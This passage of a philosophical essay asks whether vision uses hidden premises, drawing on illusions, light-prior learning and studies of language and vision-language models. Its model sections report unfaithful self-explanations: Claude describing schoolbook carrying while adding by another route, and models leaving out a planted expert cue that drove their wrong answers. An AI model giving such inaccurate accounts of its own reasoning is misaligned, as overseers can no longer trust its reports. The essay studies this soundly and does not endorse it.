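Rock and Fodor can make the same reply, because each gives perception its own reasoning system. Fodor calls such a specialised system a *module*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists two kinds of isolation among the typical features of his modules. One is limited central accessibility, which means the rest of the mind can reach little of what goes on inside the module. The other is informational encapsulation, which means the module cannot draw on information held elsewhere. A bank that keeps its credit-scoring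 formula secret has the first kind of isolation without the second, since it still uses outside information about its customers.

The first test concerns only whether information is available outside the process that uses it. Encapsulation, which Fodor (1983) thought was perhaps the most important aspect of modularity, concerns what information can enter a process. Fodor also treated access as a relation between an item of information and particular processes. For example, saying that an item is in short-term memory means that the processes of short-term memory have access to it, wherever it is in the brain. By the same reasoning, vision could store a rule that only visual processes can use.

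A rule used in vision might be unavailable to the rest of the mind even without a barrier between them. Fodor held that the mind works in an internal language, which he compared to the machine language that a computer is built to use. Hatfield points out that nothing in the theory requires visual modules to use the same language as the rest of the mind. If the languages differ, a rule about shading might be unusable outside vision because it is in the wrong language.

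In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defend the idea of an internal language and make inferential promiscuity one of its six typical properties. But they add that a representation can be usable for inference even if the structure of the mind prevents other systems from using it. They also think that the rules behind automatic logical inferences are built in and not represented. Someone who knows that the keys are in the kitchen or the hall, and then finds that they are not in the hall, will look in the kitchen. On this account, the rule behind that inference is as inaccessible as the principles of early vision.

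Inaccessibility therefore counts mainly against theories like those of Alhazen and Descartes, in which the perceiver does the inferring. These theories have to explain why the perceiver cannot use the premises for other purposes, while Rock's does not. Hatfield accepts that there are moral and legal reasons to speak of inference only when a whole person infers, but he sees no reason in principle why psychologists should not ascribe inferences to part of a person.

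The test still gives Pylyshyn a little support. If vision has only wiring, no other process could use its principles. Other processes should be able to use stored premises unless something blocks their access, and that extra assumption makes the stored-premise account less parsimonious.

### What a model says about its own sums

With computers, researchers can compare a report with the processing behind it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that could explain its advice by displaying the written rule it had just applied. The explanation was reliable because the program had used that same rule to reach its conclusion. A modern language model has no written rules to display, and it produces its explanations the same way it produces any other text.

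In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to the estimate is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

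The model used the mechanism beyond written sums, even though its report of the mechanism was wrong. The same last-digit component was active in other kinds of text, including a citation in which the year of publication follows from the journal's volume number. This is still a narrow use by Stich's standard, since in each case the component was helping to add two numbers.

The model's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal computation. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the traced computation matched the written steps. In another, which required the cosine of 23,423, the written steps included using a calculator, but the model had no calculator and its answer seems to have been a guess.

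A model learns to add by predicting the answers to many sums, but it learns to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1. Ordinary training does not check the explanation against the model's internal computation. The model would therefore probably have described carrying the 1 however it actually added, and whether or not some internal state recorded the real method. So its explanation of the sum does not show that it has no information about how it adds.

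For the same reason, a correct report would have shown very little. If the model had carried the 1, its explanation would have been true but could still have come from a textbook.

### When an explanation leaves out the cause

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment that started with a known cause. Language models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had concluded in favour of a particular option, which was always wrong. Without this sentence, the models chose that option about 22 per cent of the time. Adding it raised the rate by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B.

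The models then had to explain their answers. Three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. The other explanations left the expert out, although the sentence about the expert was still in the prompt.

Eftekharizadeh points out that this omission fits two accounts. The computation that produces the explanation may ignore the expert, or the expert's opinion may influence the explanation without being mentioned in it. More transcripts cannot show which account is right, so the study examined the models' internals.

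In one model, a single direction in the activations predicted which option the expert had named, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Changing the activations along this direction also affected the start of the explanation more than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting procedure with scrambled labels, which gave a direction unrelated to the option named. Changing the activations along that direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so the larger effect is not good evidence that the explanation used the information.

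Most of the effect therefore did not depend on what the expert had said. A fourth model passed this kind of check on one measure, but the changes being compared were of unequal size, so the result is hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanations' access to the cause was not established, though this does not rule it out. The experiment does show that information can be present in a model and strongly affect its answer while hardly ever appearing in its explanation.

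### Can training make the reports accurate?

Even an accurate self-report may rest on evidence that anyone could use. Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to their own minds when they can know their mental states in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A person knows that she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, whereas others have to judge from her expression or what she says.

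Models can sometimes identify their own *sampling temperature*, a setting that determines how much chance enters into the choice of each word, even though it is not part of the prompt. The evidence suggests that they do this without privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* cites experiments in which the reports followed the style of the text the model had just written, not the actual setting, so any reader of that text could make the same guess. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 study also found that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted that of other models.

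*Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared a model trained on its own behaviour with a second model trained on the same data. Both judged claims about how the first model would behave if a prompt were changed. If the first model had privileged access, it should have done better, because it could add inside information to what it learned from the data. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each took both roles. Training substantially improved their predictions, even on a different kind of prompt, but the second model did just as well as the first. The improvement could therefore have come entirely from outside evidence, much as a vision scientist learns about human vision.

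The best evidence on the other side comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). The researchers used existing analysis methods to find out what parts of a model represent and what altering its activations does. They then trained models on tens of thousands of these results, stated in words. The trained models could describe cases they had not seen, and a model usually explained its own computations better than a different model did.

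The ability was not always there before training. It was greater when the explaining model resembled the one it was explaining. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this results from how the models are built and is not a sign of introspection. A model already processes information in its own internal format, whereas another model first has to learn to translate that format.

This is a fair objection to the word "introspection", but it matters less for the first test, which asks only whether information inside one process can reach another. If a description depends on the activations that the model receives, then the information has reached the part of the model that produces words. Training may have built the route, in which case the model's earlier failure to report the information did not show that the information was missing. (Strictly, the trained models explained the versions of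 themselves from before the training.)

### Does a new fact reach its consequences?

For the other half of the test, an experimenter can give a model a new fact and see how the model uses it. Suppose the experimenter uses ROME to edit a model's weights so that it places the Space Needle in Rome. A person who came to believe this would also place the tower in Italy. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences with about 5,000 edits. ROME and other leading methods often failed to change the related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results.

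Ordinary training could have a similar problem. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on made-up statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. The models had no such difficulty when the prompt included the original statement.

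The contrast makes sense if facts in the weights are retrieved by keys, as ROME assumes. The composer's name may then retrieve the title even though the title doesn't retrieve the name. A fact stated in the prompt, however, produces activations, which many later parts of the network can use.

Some activations are very widely available. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. When researchers made the pattern much stronger, the model brought up the bridge in response to all sorts of questions, including one about which McDonald's food has the most calories. This shows that the pattern can affect answers on almost any subject, but it doesn't show that the pattern leads to sensible inferences.

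Researchers found that they could reduce the reversal curse by also training models on text in reverse order. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that models generally used facts more flexibly when the facts were in the prompt than when they had learned them in training. But models did learn some reversals from training when these belonged to a larger body of knowledge. They also used trained facts more flexibly when the researchers had a model draw out the consequences of the training texts and added these to the training data.

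Models can even draw conclusions that no training text states. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, because the evidence comes from training, not the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. A model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

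Models can also describe habits they learned in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks, so what they had learned affected their descriptions of themselves as well as their choices.

Combining facts can still be difficult. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) trained models including GPT-4o on pairs of invented facts that together implied a third. The models could combine two new facts only if they wrote out the steps, but they could sometimes combine a new fact with one they already knew without doing so.

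How a fact enters the model also makes a large difference. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used false facts in tasks several steps removed from them, such as rough numerical estimates, and whether they kept to these facts when challenged. Facts inserted with editing methods like ROME did poorly on these tests. Facts the models had learned from many varied documents often behaved like genuine knowledge, except when they contradicted basic facts about the world.

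These results make it risky to conclude that a system has no encoded knowledge of a principle just because it can't use that principle outside one process. Researchers can write a fact into a model's weights and show that it changes the model's answers, yet the model can still be wrong about what follows from that fact. A model that learns the same fact from varied documents may get many of these consequences right. Similarly, a visual system that learned about light only by judging shapes might be unable to use this information for anything else, even if it had stored it.

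## Second test: does what people see change when they learn better?

The second test is whether knowledge from elsewhere in the mind can affect the visual system, whereas the first was whether a principle in the visual system can be used elsewhere. Pylyshyn says that early vision follows its constraints even when the observer knows that they fail for the scene. In ordinary reasoning, by contrast, a woman who hears a key in the door may assume that her husband is home, but she will drop the idea as soon as she remembers that he is abroad.

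Pylyshyn's central case is the display of moving dots that people see as a solid object turning in depth. Observers see the depth even though they know that the monitor or projection screen is flat. If the visual system were testing a hypothesis, as Helmholtz thought, observers with good reason to think that there is no rigid object should not even consider the hypothesis that there is one.

This case is a little less clear than it looks, because experimenters usually compute the dots' movements from an imaginary rigid object. An observer who says the display depicts a rigid object would therefore be right, and knowing that the screen is flat gives her no reason to change that answer.

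The Müller-Lyer illusion avoids this problem. It consists of two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with the arrowheads reversed, so that their fins spread outwards. The line with the spreading fins looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. Pylyshyn adds that the Ames room still makes one person look like a giant to an observer who built the room. In these cases the observer's belief is about exactly what she sees, but it doesn't change how it looks to her.

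Helpful examples in plain view can also have no effect. Kanizsa drew a partly covered shape that could easily be a regular octagon, and put complete octagons on either side of it. People still see a more complicated, lopsided shape continuing behind the cover.

### What counts as an effect of knowledge

Beliefs affect what people see in some ways. Someone who expects a gruesome scene in a film may look away and miss it. Pylyshyn therefore uses a narrower idea, *cognitive penetration*, which is a change in what someone sees that makes logical sense given what they believe or want. Solving a crossword and working out what caused a noise outside the window are both open to this kind of influence, because new information changes the answer in a way that fits its content. Looking away from the film doesn't count, because the belief only changes what reaches the eyes.

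He accepts that knowledge can affect perception in two ways. One is attention, which acts before early vision by selecting a place or a simple physical property, such as a colour. The other is judgement, which acts after early vision, when a person uses memory to decide what the shapes are.

People who sort day-old chicks by sex illustrate the first route. The work takes years to learn, and the experts generally cannot say how they do it. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar found that the experts had learned where to look and which contrasting features to look for. Novices who were told where to look quickly became good at the task. On Pylyshyn's account, this instruction only directed their attention to the right place and left their visual system unchanged. Attention can select things only by their physical properties. Being a Rembrandt is not a physical property, so people cannot set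 their attention to pick out Rembrandts.

The second route is harder to rule out, because an experimenter learns what people see mainly from what they report. Biederman and two colleagues reported in 1982 that people detect an object better in a scene where it belongs, such as a toaster in a kitchen and not in a street. They measured this with a statistic that is meant to separate sensitivity from a mere readiness to say yes:

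d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

Hits are the proportion of "yes" answers when the object is there, and false alarms are the proportion when it is not. The function z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, so 0.84 becomes about 1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.16 becomes about −1.

Suppose that the results were as follows (the figures are invented).

| Scene | Hits | False alarms | d′ with its own false alarms | d′ with pooled false alarms |
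|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster in a kitchen | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Toaster in a street | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

People in this example are equally good at detecting toasters in both scenes, but they say yes more readily in kitchens. If the experimenter averages the false alarms over both scenes, which gives 0.33, this readiness looks like better vision. Biederman and his colleagues had averaged theirs this way. Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson calculated separate rates and found that the scene affected only people's willingness to say the object was there. Pylyshyn warns that even a real difference in d′ need not arise in early vision, because the size of the difference depends on which wrong answers the experiment allows.

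### Hints and hidden pictures

Some pictures look like scattered blots until the viewer suddenly sees a dog or a ship. If a hint helps the viewer see the object, knowledge might be changing the percept itself. Pylyshyn's main evidence is a 1985 experiment by Reynolds. Only 9 per cent of people who did not know that the blots could form a meaningful object saw one. Telling people that there was an object made them much faster and more accurate. Telling them what class of object it was made them more likely to recognise it but no faster, and they took about four seconds.

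Pylyshyn points out that normal vision takes a few tenths of a second, so taking four seconds suggests a search. Someone who knows that the picture contains an object keeps moving her attention over the blots until she finds a good place to start, and early vision then assembles the object from there. This explains the effect of the first hint well, but it less obviously explains the effect of the second, because knowing the class of object did make people more likely to recognise it. Pylyshyn can attribute this to judgement, since naming an object requires memory, but the experiment does not show whether the hint affected how people named the object or how they visually grouped the blots.

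The shapes hidden in random-dot stereograms provide a cleaner comparison. John Frisby and Jane Clatworthy found in 1975 that telling people what they ought to see, or showing them a solid model of it, did not significantly help them see the shape. Having seen the same stereogram before did help, and the benefit lasted at least three weeks. Other experiments found that the benefit of such practice carries over poorly when the figure is turned or falls on another part of the retina, whereas a belief about the figure's shape would still apply.

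### The return of the New Look

Bruner's idea that needs and beliefs shape perception became popular again from the 1990s, and psychologists published many new experiments supporting it. In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that none of these experiments had yet shown a true effect of belief on what people see. Their objections are mostly about method, and several extend Pylyshyn's two routes.

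People's answers can change because they guess what the experimenter wants. In a well-known experiment, people wearing a heavy backpack estimated that a hill was steeper than people without one did. Frank Durgin and colleagues repeated it but told some participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles. The weight did not raise those participants' estimates.

Another objection is named after the painter El Greco, whose figures are unusually tall and thin. Some people once thought he had an eye defect that stretched everything he saw, but it would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the figures he painted would have come out normal. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to a report that people who recall a bad deed see the room as darker. They replaced the numbered rating scale with patches of grey. If recalling a bad deed made everything look darker,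 the patches should have looked darker too, and the effect should have cancelled out. Participants who recalled a bad deed still chose darker patches, so the difference could not have been in how things looked.

Firestone and Scholl also argued that some effects come from memory rather than perception. Earlier researchers had found that people recognise briefly flashed words better when the words concern morality, and suggested that such words are easier to see. Firestone and Scholl got the same result with words about clothing, such as "pyjamas". The effect probably arises because related words prime one another in memory, whatever their topic.

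The journal published the article with about thirty commentaries. Gary Lupyan replied that calling an effect "just" attention or "just" memory does not show that it isn't perceptual. Attention can alter how a thing looks, and people can direct it at features and kinds of object as well as at places. Andy Clark added that in predictive processing theories, expectations shape perception partly through attention. Firestone and Scholl had mainly wanted to exclude cases in which attention only selects the input, much as moving the eyes does.

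The criticisms of method are convincing for the experiments they address, and without those experiments Bruner's view has much less support. But they do not settle where perception ends. Pylyshyn lets the boundary move. He says that a judgement can become automatic with practice, and that if memory and belief can also no longer affect it, it counts as part of the visual system. A critic could object that this protects his thesis by definition. But he also describes early vision independently, as the part that works out surfaces and shapes, so the thesis can still be tested where that description clearly applies.

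*Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review by Seriès and Seitz of how people acquire expectations, offers some evidence that seems to go against Pylyshyn. Seriès and Seitz distinguish *structural* expectations, such as the assumption that light comes from above, from *contextual* ones, which apply only in certain situations. Contextual expectations can change quickly, sometimes through instructions alone. A flock of ducks nearby makes people more likely to see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck, and people are more likely to see it as a rabbit at Easter than in October. But Pylyshyn's two routes are most likely to matter with ambiguous figures, because which version people see depends partly on where they attend, and deciding that a drawing is a rabbit involves recognition.

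### Two things to know about a mask

Pylyshyn admits that the hollow mask might be a case of knowledge overriding early vision. The observer has two pieces of knowledge that conflict. If she has walked round the mask, she knows that this face is hollow, but it still looks solid, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. She also knows that faces in general stick out, and this does seem to affect what she sees.

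If perception uses general knowledge about faces as a premise, it is odd that it doesn't also use the more specific and better supported fact about this mask. A person reasoning from both would conclude that the mask is hollow. The result therefore fits special machinery for faces better than it fits reasoning from everything the observer knows. Pylyshyn cites evidence that a distinct area of the brain deals with faces. The result also fits a separate reasoning system of the kind Rock proposed, if that system has a premise about faces but no access to what the observer learned by walking round the mask.

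The order of events is more of a problem for Pylyshyn. The visual system must classify an image as a face before it can apply a rule about faces, but he places recognition after early vision. He therefore needs the special machinery to respond to face-like patterns without drawing on memory. This is possible, since he allows early vision a small store of its own, even a table of shapes. But he then allows early vision to contain something that looks very much like stored knowledge, as long as the rest of the mind cannot change it.

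### Changing the assumption about light

A perceptual system unaffected by a person's beliefs might still learn from experience. But the Müller-Lyer illusion probably does not depend on growing up among buildings with straight edges and square corners. In *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (2025), Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argue against the old theory that it does. Other animals are subject to the illusion, it occurs in touch as well as vision, and people born blind see it soon after an operation gives them sight.

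The assumption that light comes from above is different, because experimenters can change it in a few hours. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, first had people judge shaded discs turned to various angles, and used the answers to work out where each observer assumed the light came from. They then trained the observers by touch, using a device that made a disc feel like a bump only if it would be one with the light 30 degrees to one side of that direction. The assumed direction moved slightly towards the new one, and the shift carried over to judgements of how light or dark the two sides of a folded card looked.

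In a later experiment on such learning, *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) trained people for about three hours on one day, and some of them for another hour and a half the next day. The 11 people who learned by touch showed the effect from the first test onwards. Those tested over the following week still showed it, although they had spent that week in ordinary surroundings, where the light presumably came mostly from overhead.

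The model that Adams and her colleagues used makes it possible to see exactly what changed. Let θ be the position of a disc's brightest edge, measured from the top, and let μ be the direction of light that the observer assumes. If the disc is a bump, the light comes from θ, and if it is a hollow, it comes from the opposite side. With bumps and hollows equally likely, the odds in favour of a bump are

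e^(2κ cos(θ − μ)),

where κ expresses how firmly the observer assumes that direction. The model supposes that people answer "bump" as often as these odds imply. With κ set to 1, a full shift of 30 degrees to the right would have the following effect.

| Brightest edge of the disc | "Bump" answers, light assumed overhead | "Bump" answers, light assumed 30° to the right |
|---|---|---|
| At the top | 88% | 85% |
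| 80° to the right | 59% | 78% |
| 80° to the left | 59% | 34% |

Changing one number, μ, has changed every answer, some very slightly and others enough to turn a likely bump into a likely hollow.

But a system could produce the same answers without a state for the direction of light. By a standard rule of trigonometry, the exponent equals

(2κ cos μ) cos θ + (2κ sin μ) sin θ.

Here cos θ measures how far the shading runs from top to bottom, and sin θ how far it runs from right to left. The expression is therefore a weighted sum of two simple comparisons, which a single network unit could compute. Training would change the unit's weights from 2 and 0 to about 1.7 and 1. Kobayashi and colleagues calculate each person's assumed direction of light from two fitted weights of this kind. Judgements of shape alone cannot show whether the visual system stores an assumed direction of light or only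 the two weights.

The transfer to the folded card matters more, because a unit that handles only discs would not affect responses to the card. It also makes it unlikely that the observers had only learned to answer "bump" for certain discs, which would be a change in judgement rather than vision. However, in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, Champion and Adams (2007) found that training by touch changed the assumed direction of light when people judged shapes, but not when they searched for an odd disc among many. Kobayashi and colleagues also found no correlation between the light directions the same people assumed when judging shape and when judging lightness, although the two should correlate if both tasks used the same assumption.

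What people learn can also depend on the situation. Kerrigan and Adams (2013), in *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, trained people with red light from roughly overhead and green light from one side. These people learned to assume a direction about 10 degrees different for green light, but kept their usual assumption for red. Not every effect of touch lasts, though. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* reports that touch strongly but temporarily altered the shape people saw in patterned surfaces, so it probably did not change any standing assumption about patterns.

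### Did a prior change, or the wiring?

In a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Rescorla uses the 2004 experiment against Orlandi's view that vision relies on regularities without representing them. He grants that Orlandi can say the visual system was wired differently after the training, but objects that this does not explain why this particular training led to these particular percepts. The same description would have been true if the observers had begun to see every disc as a hollow. If the visual system has a prior about the direction of light, the explanation is straightforward. Touch indicated that the light came from one side, the prior moved to that side, and the percepts changed to match.

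Rescorla mentions another experiment, in which Marc Ernst exposed people to objects whose stiffness was correlated with their brightness, although the two are normally unrelated. Afterwards, stiffer objects looked brighter. A prior that now links the two properties predicts this effect and its direction.

According to Rescorla, Orlandi answers that experience alters the wiring in response to changed conditions, and that those conditions explain what people see. People assume that light comes from above because it usually does. If that fact explains the assumption, Orlandi sees no need for the assumption as an extra step between the world and the percept. Rescorla replies that an intermediate cause still explains its effect. The masses of the sun and the planets explain the force on a planet, and that force still explains how the planet accelerates.

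That reply is right, but it shows only that some intermediate state exists, and altered wiring would count as one. Orlandi could better defend the wiring account by specifying how experience alters the wiring. A definite learning rule would exclude some outcomes, whereas "the wiring changed" is compatible with all of them. If training adjusts the two weights in the formula above whenever touch contradicts the first impression, the weights will move towards the values that suit light from the side, and what people see will change just as Rescorla's prior predicts.

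One 2010 result gives this defence some support. A second group could touch the shapes and see them in depth with both eyes, so they had more evidence about where the light was. They learned much less than the people who had only touch. A third group could not touch the shapes and received the depth information only at intervals, after they had formed an impression. They learned as much as the touch-only group. Adams and colleagues conclude that learning depends on an "oops" factor, the overturning of an initial mistake. If vision simply updated a belief about light in proportion to the evidence, more evidence should not have reduced the learning. A network that adjusts its weights only when its output is wrong would show this pattern of learning. Rescorla could accept such a rule, however, because his account requires the visual system to hold a prior but not to revise it ideally.

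In some cases, people do not even need feedback. In an experiment that Seriès and Seitz describe, people watched faint lines drifting across a screen. At first they misjudged the direction as one would expect if they assumed that things move slowly. Experimenters then showed one group faster lines, without telling them whether their answers were right, and after three days the error had reversed. There is also some evidence that long exposure to fast movement leads cells in a motion-sensitive area of the brain to respond most strongly to higher speeds. Orlandi's account needs this sort of detail. It does not refute Rescorla, however, because Seriès and Seitz think that one way a brain could hold a prior is through a population of cells tuned to the more common speeds.

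### Being told and being retuned

These experiments are consistent with the evidence about illusions, because experience can retune a process even if being told a fact does not change it. A single sentence may be enough to teach someone a fact, which can then affect any relevant task until the person stops believing it. Retuning usually takes many examples. The people who learned by touch needed hundreds of trials, and what they learned lasted through a week of light from above, although they surely never believed that lamps and the sun had moved.

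Visible evidence can also change what people see at once. Colombo describes an experiment by Morgenstern and colleagues in which barely perceptible shadows outweighed the assumption that light comes from above. On Pylyshyn's view, such shadows can change what people see, while a statement about the lamp cannot, because the shadows reach early vision through the eyes.

Pylyshyn's theory requires early vision to be unaffected by what people are told, and the illusions support this. The theory still allows early vision to change. Pylyshyn says that tuning by repetition is not cognitive penetration, because the change doesn't follow from the content of a belief. Bruner's theory requires beliefs to alter percepts directly, and so do the theories of Alhazen and Descartes, who attributed perception to the ordinary intellect. The Müller-Lyer lines are a serious difficulty for them. Descartes replied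 that childhood habits are hard to break, which amounts to saying that adult perception no longer responds to the intellect.

Rock's view doesn't depend on either effect. The separate reasoning system he proposes could be unaffected by a person's beliefs, because it has no access to them, and its premises could stay the same for life. Retuning does support his view and Rescorla's, because a stored premise that experience can revise naturally explains why learning spreads from discs to folded cards. Orlandi's view requires that retuning can happen without any state that stands for the direction of light. The two weights show that it can, at least for one task.

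A direct comparison would separate the two kinds of influence in the case of light. One group would read that the lamp in the display was on the right, and another would spend several hours touching shapes consistent with a lamp on the right. If Pylyshyn is correct, only the second group should see the discs differently, and they should continue to for a while after being told that the lamp had been overhead.

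## The second test applied to vision-language models

To run the second test on a vision-language model, an experimenter can show it the Müller-Lyer lines, tell it that they are equal in length and ask which one looks longer. People pick the line with the spreading fins even when they know the lines are equal. A model may pick the same line by drawing on stored knowledge of the illusion.

The Müller-Lyer lines appear in many textbooks and web pages, usually with a note that they are equal although one looks longer. A model that learned from this text could recognise the figure and repeat what people say about it. Telling the model that the lines are equal would then not change its answer, since the text already included that fact. Similarly, someone blind from birth who had read about the illusion could say which line looks longer to sighted people, and would not change her answer on hearing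 that the lines are equal.

Recognition can also cause a model to make mistakes. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) made look-alikes of ten famous illusions that lacked the illusion, such as arrows whose shafts really differed in length and a duck that was plainly a duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, the leading models in the study, treated most of the look-alikes as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began by calling the picture a visual illusion. They also reported illusions in some of the plain pictures included as controls.

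Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked models and people two separate questions about a pair of circles: which was bigger, and which appeared bigger. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for people. They also tested fake illusions, in which the circle that should appear bigger really was bigger. On the fakes that matched illusions each model had got fully right, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 14.3 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 never did, while people scored 100 per cent. GPT-4o's errors on the fakes could plausibly be explained by its recognising the figure. That explanation is less convincing for Claude, which did nearly as badly when the surrounding circles were missing.

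### Twenty-five illusions and eight ways of asking

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried to separate the effect of the picture from the effect of recognising it. Watanabe made new drawings of 25 classical illusions in three versions. The normal version shows the illusion. The reversed version swaps the parts that cause it, such as the arrowheads on a pair of lines, so that the other line should look longer. The control version leaves those parts out. Watanabe made four drawings of each version, varying the colours, sizes and layouts, for a total of 300 images.

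Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered questions about every image, with and without thinking (reasoning before the answer). The instructions had eight levels, shown here for the Müller-Lyer lines.

| Level | What the model is told | What it is asked |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The line that should look shorter is slightly longer | Which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Nothing | Which looks longer? |
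| Warning | Not to be fooled by appearances | Which looks longer? |
| Physical fact | Nothing | Which is actually longer? |
| Illusion | The figure is an illusion | Which looks longer? |
| Kind | It is an illusion of length | Which looks longer? |
| Name | It is the Müller-Lyer illusion | Which looks longer? |
| Truth | The lines are equal | Which looks longer? |

With three wordings for each level and 16 repetitions of each, the experiment produced 460,800 one-word answers.

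For 13 of the illusions, the model could name either side or answer "same". The number of illusory answers alone would be misleading, because a model with a habit of answering "top" would often seem to fall for the illusion. Watanabe therefore calculated

D = (answers naming the illusion's side) / (answers naming either side)

over the normal and reversed images together. Suppose a model answers "top" every time. Swapping the arrowheads moves the illusion from the top line to the bottom one, so "top" is the illusory answer for half the images and the opposite answer for the other half. D is then 0.5, which means that the arrowheads had no effect on which side the model chose. If the answers always follow the arrowheads, D is 1, and if they always go against the illusion, D is 0.

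The other 12 illusions came with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusory answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images, so the score is 0 when there is no effect.

The table shows the main results. Watanabe counted an illusion as driven by the stimulus if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its measure lay entirely above the value for no effect.

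| Model | Illusory answers about the physical fact | Illusory answers about appearance, after the truth | D after the truth | Illusions driven by the stimulus, after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

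The models seldom gave the illusory answer when asked for the physical fact, but they usually gave it when asked how the picture looked, even after being told the truth. Telling them that the figure was an illusion, or which illusion it was, did not reduce illusory answers about appearance either. Only the warning did, perhaps because the models treated it as a request for the physical fact.

The false fact had little effect on the illusion images, where D stayed between 0.81 and 0.87. On the control images, Sonnet's answers usually matched the same sort of statement, and it chose the other side in only 16 per cent of the answers that named a side. Something about the illusion images therefore affected Sonnet's answers more than the false statement did. The results for Haiku without thinking are harder to interpret. On the control images, it tended to choose the side that the statement had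 *not* named, apparently because the question began with "even so".

### Recognising the figure and responding to the picture

For five figures, the models' answers seem to have come from recognition. The Fraser spiral is a set of circles that looks like a spiral because of the twisted pattern along them, and the models still labelled it a spiral when the twist was gone. They also described the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern as moving or shimmering in control versions that look still to people. These three controls drew the illusory answer in 94 to 100 per cent of cases. Kanizsa's triangle is suggested by notches at its corners. In its control the notches faced outwards, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90 per cent of the time, and Sonnet did so more often than for the real figure.

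The fifth figure, the "rotating snakes", shows that models can reach the same answer in different ways. Both models nearly always said that the control version rotated, although people see it as still. But Sonnet with thinking also named the direction in which people would see the real figure turn, and changed its answer when the pattern was reversed (D = 0.99 for the neutral question). Haiku named the same direction regardless of the pattern.

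Summaries of the models' thinking also suggest that the models recognized the illusions. In a check before the main experiment, the summaries included the illusion's name and typical answer before the model answered. Models' descriptions of their own processing can be wrong, as Claude's description of how it adds was, but these summaries are consistent with the answers on the control images.

Eight of Sonnet's 13 two-sided illusions had a D of at least 0.98 after the truth, so its answers to these depended on details of the drawing. This does not show that anything in Sonnet represents one line as longer. Sonnet could detect which line has the spreading fins and apply a learned sentence, such as "the line with spreading fins looks longer". Swapping the arrowheads would then swap the answer, and D would be 1 without any distortion of length. Watanabe similarly cautions that the models may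 have learned how people describe such figures and that the data cannot rule this out.

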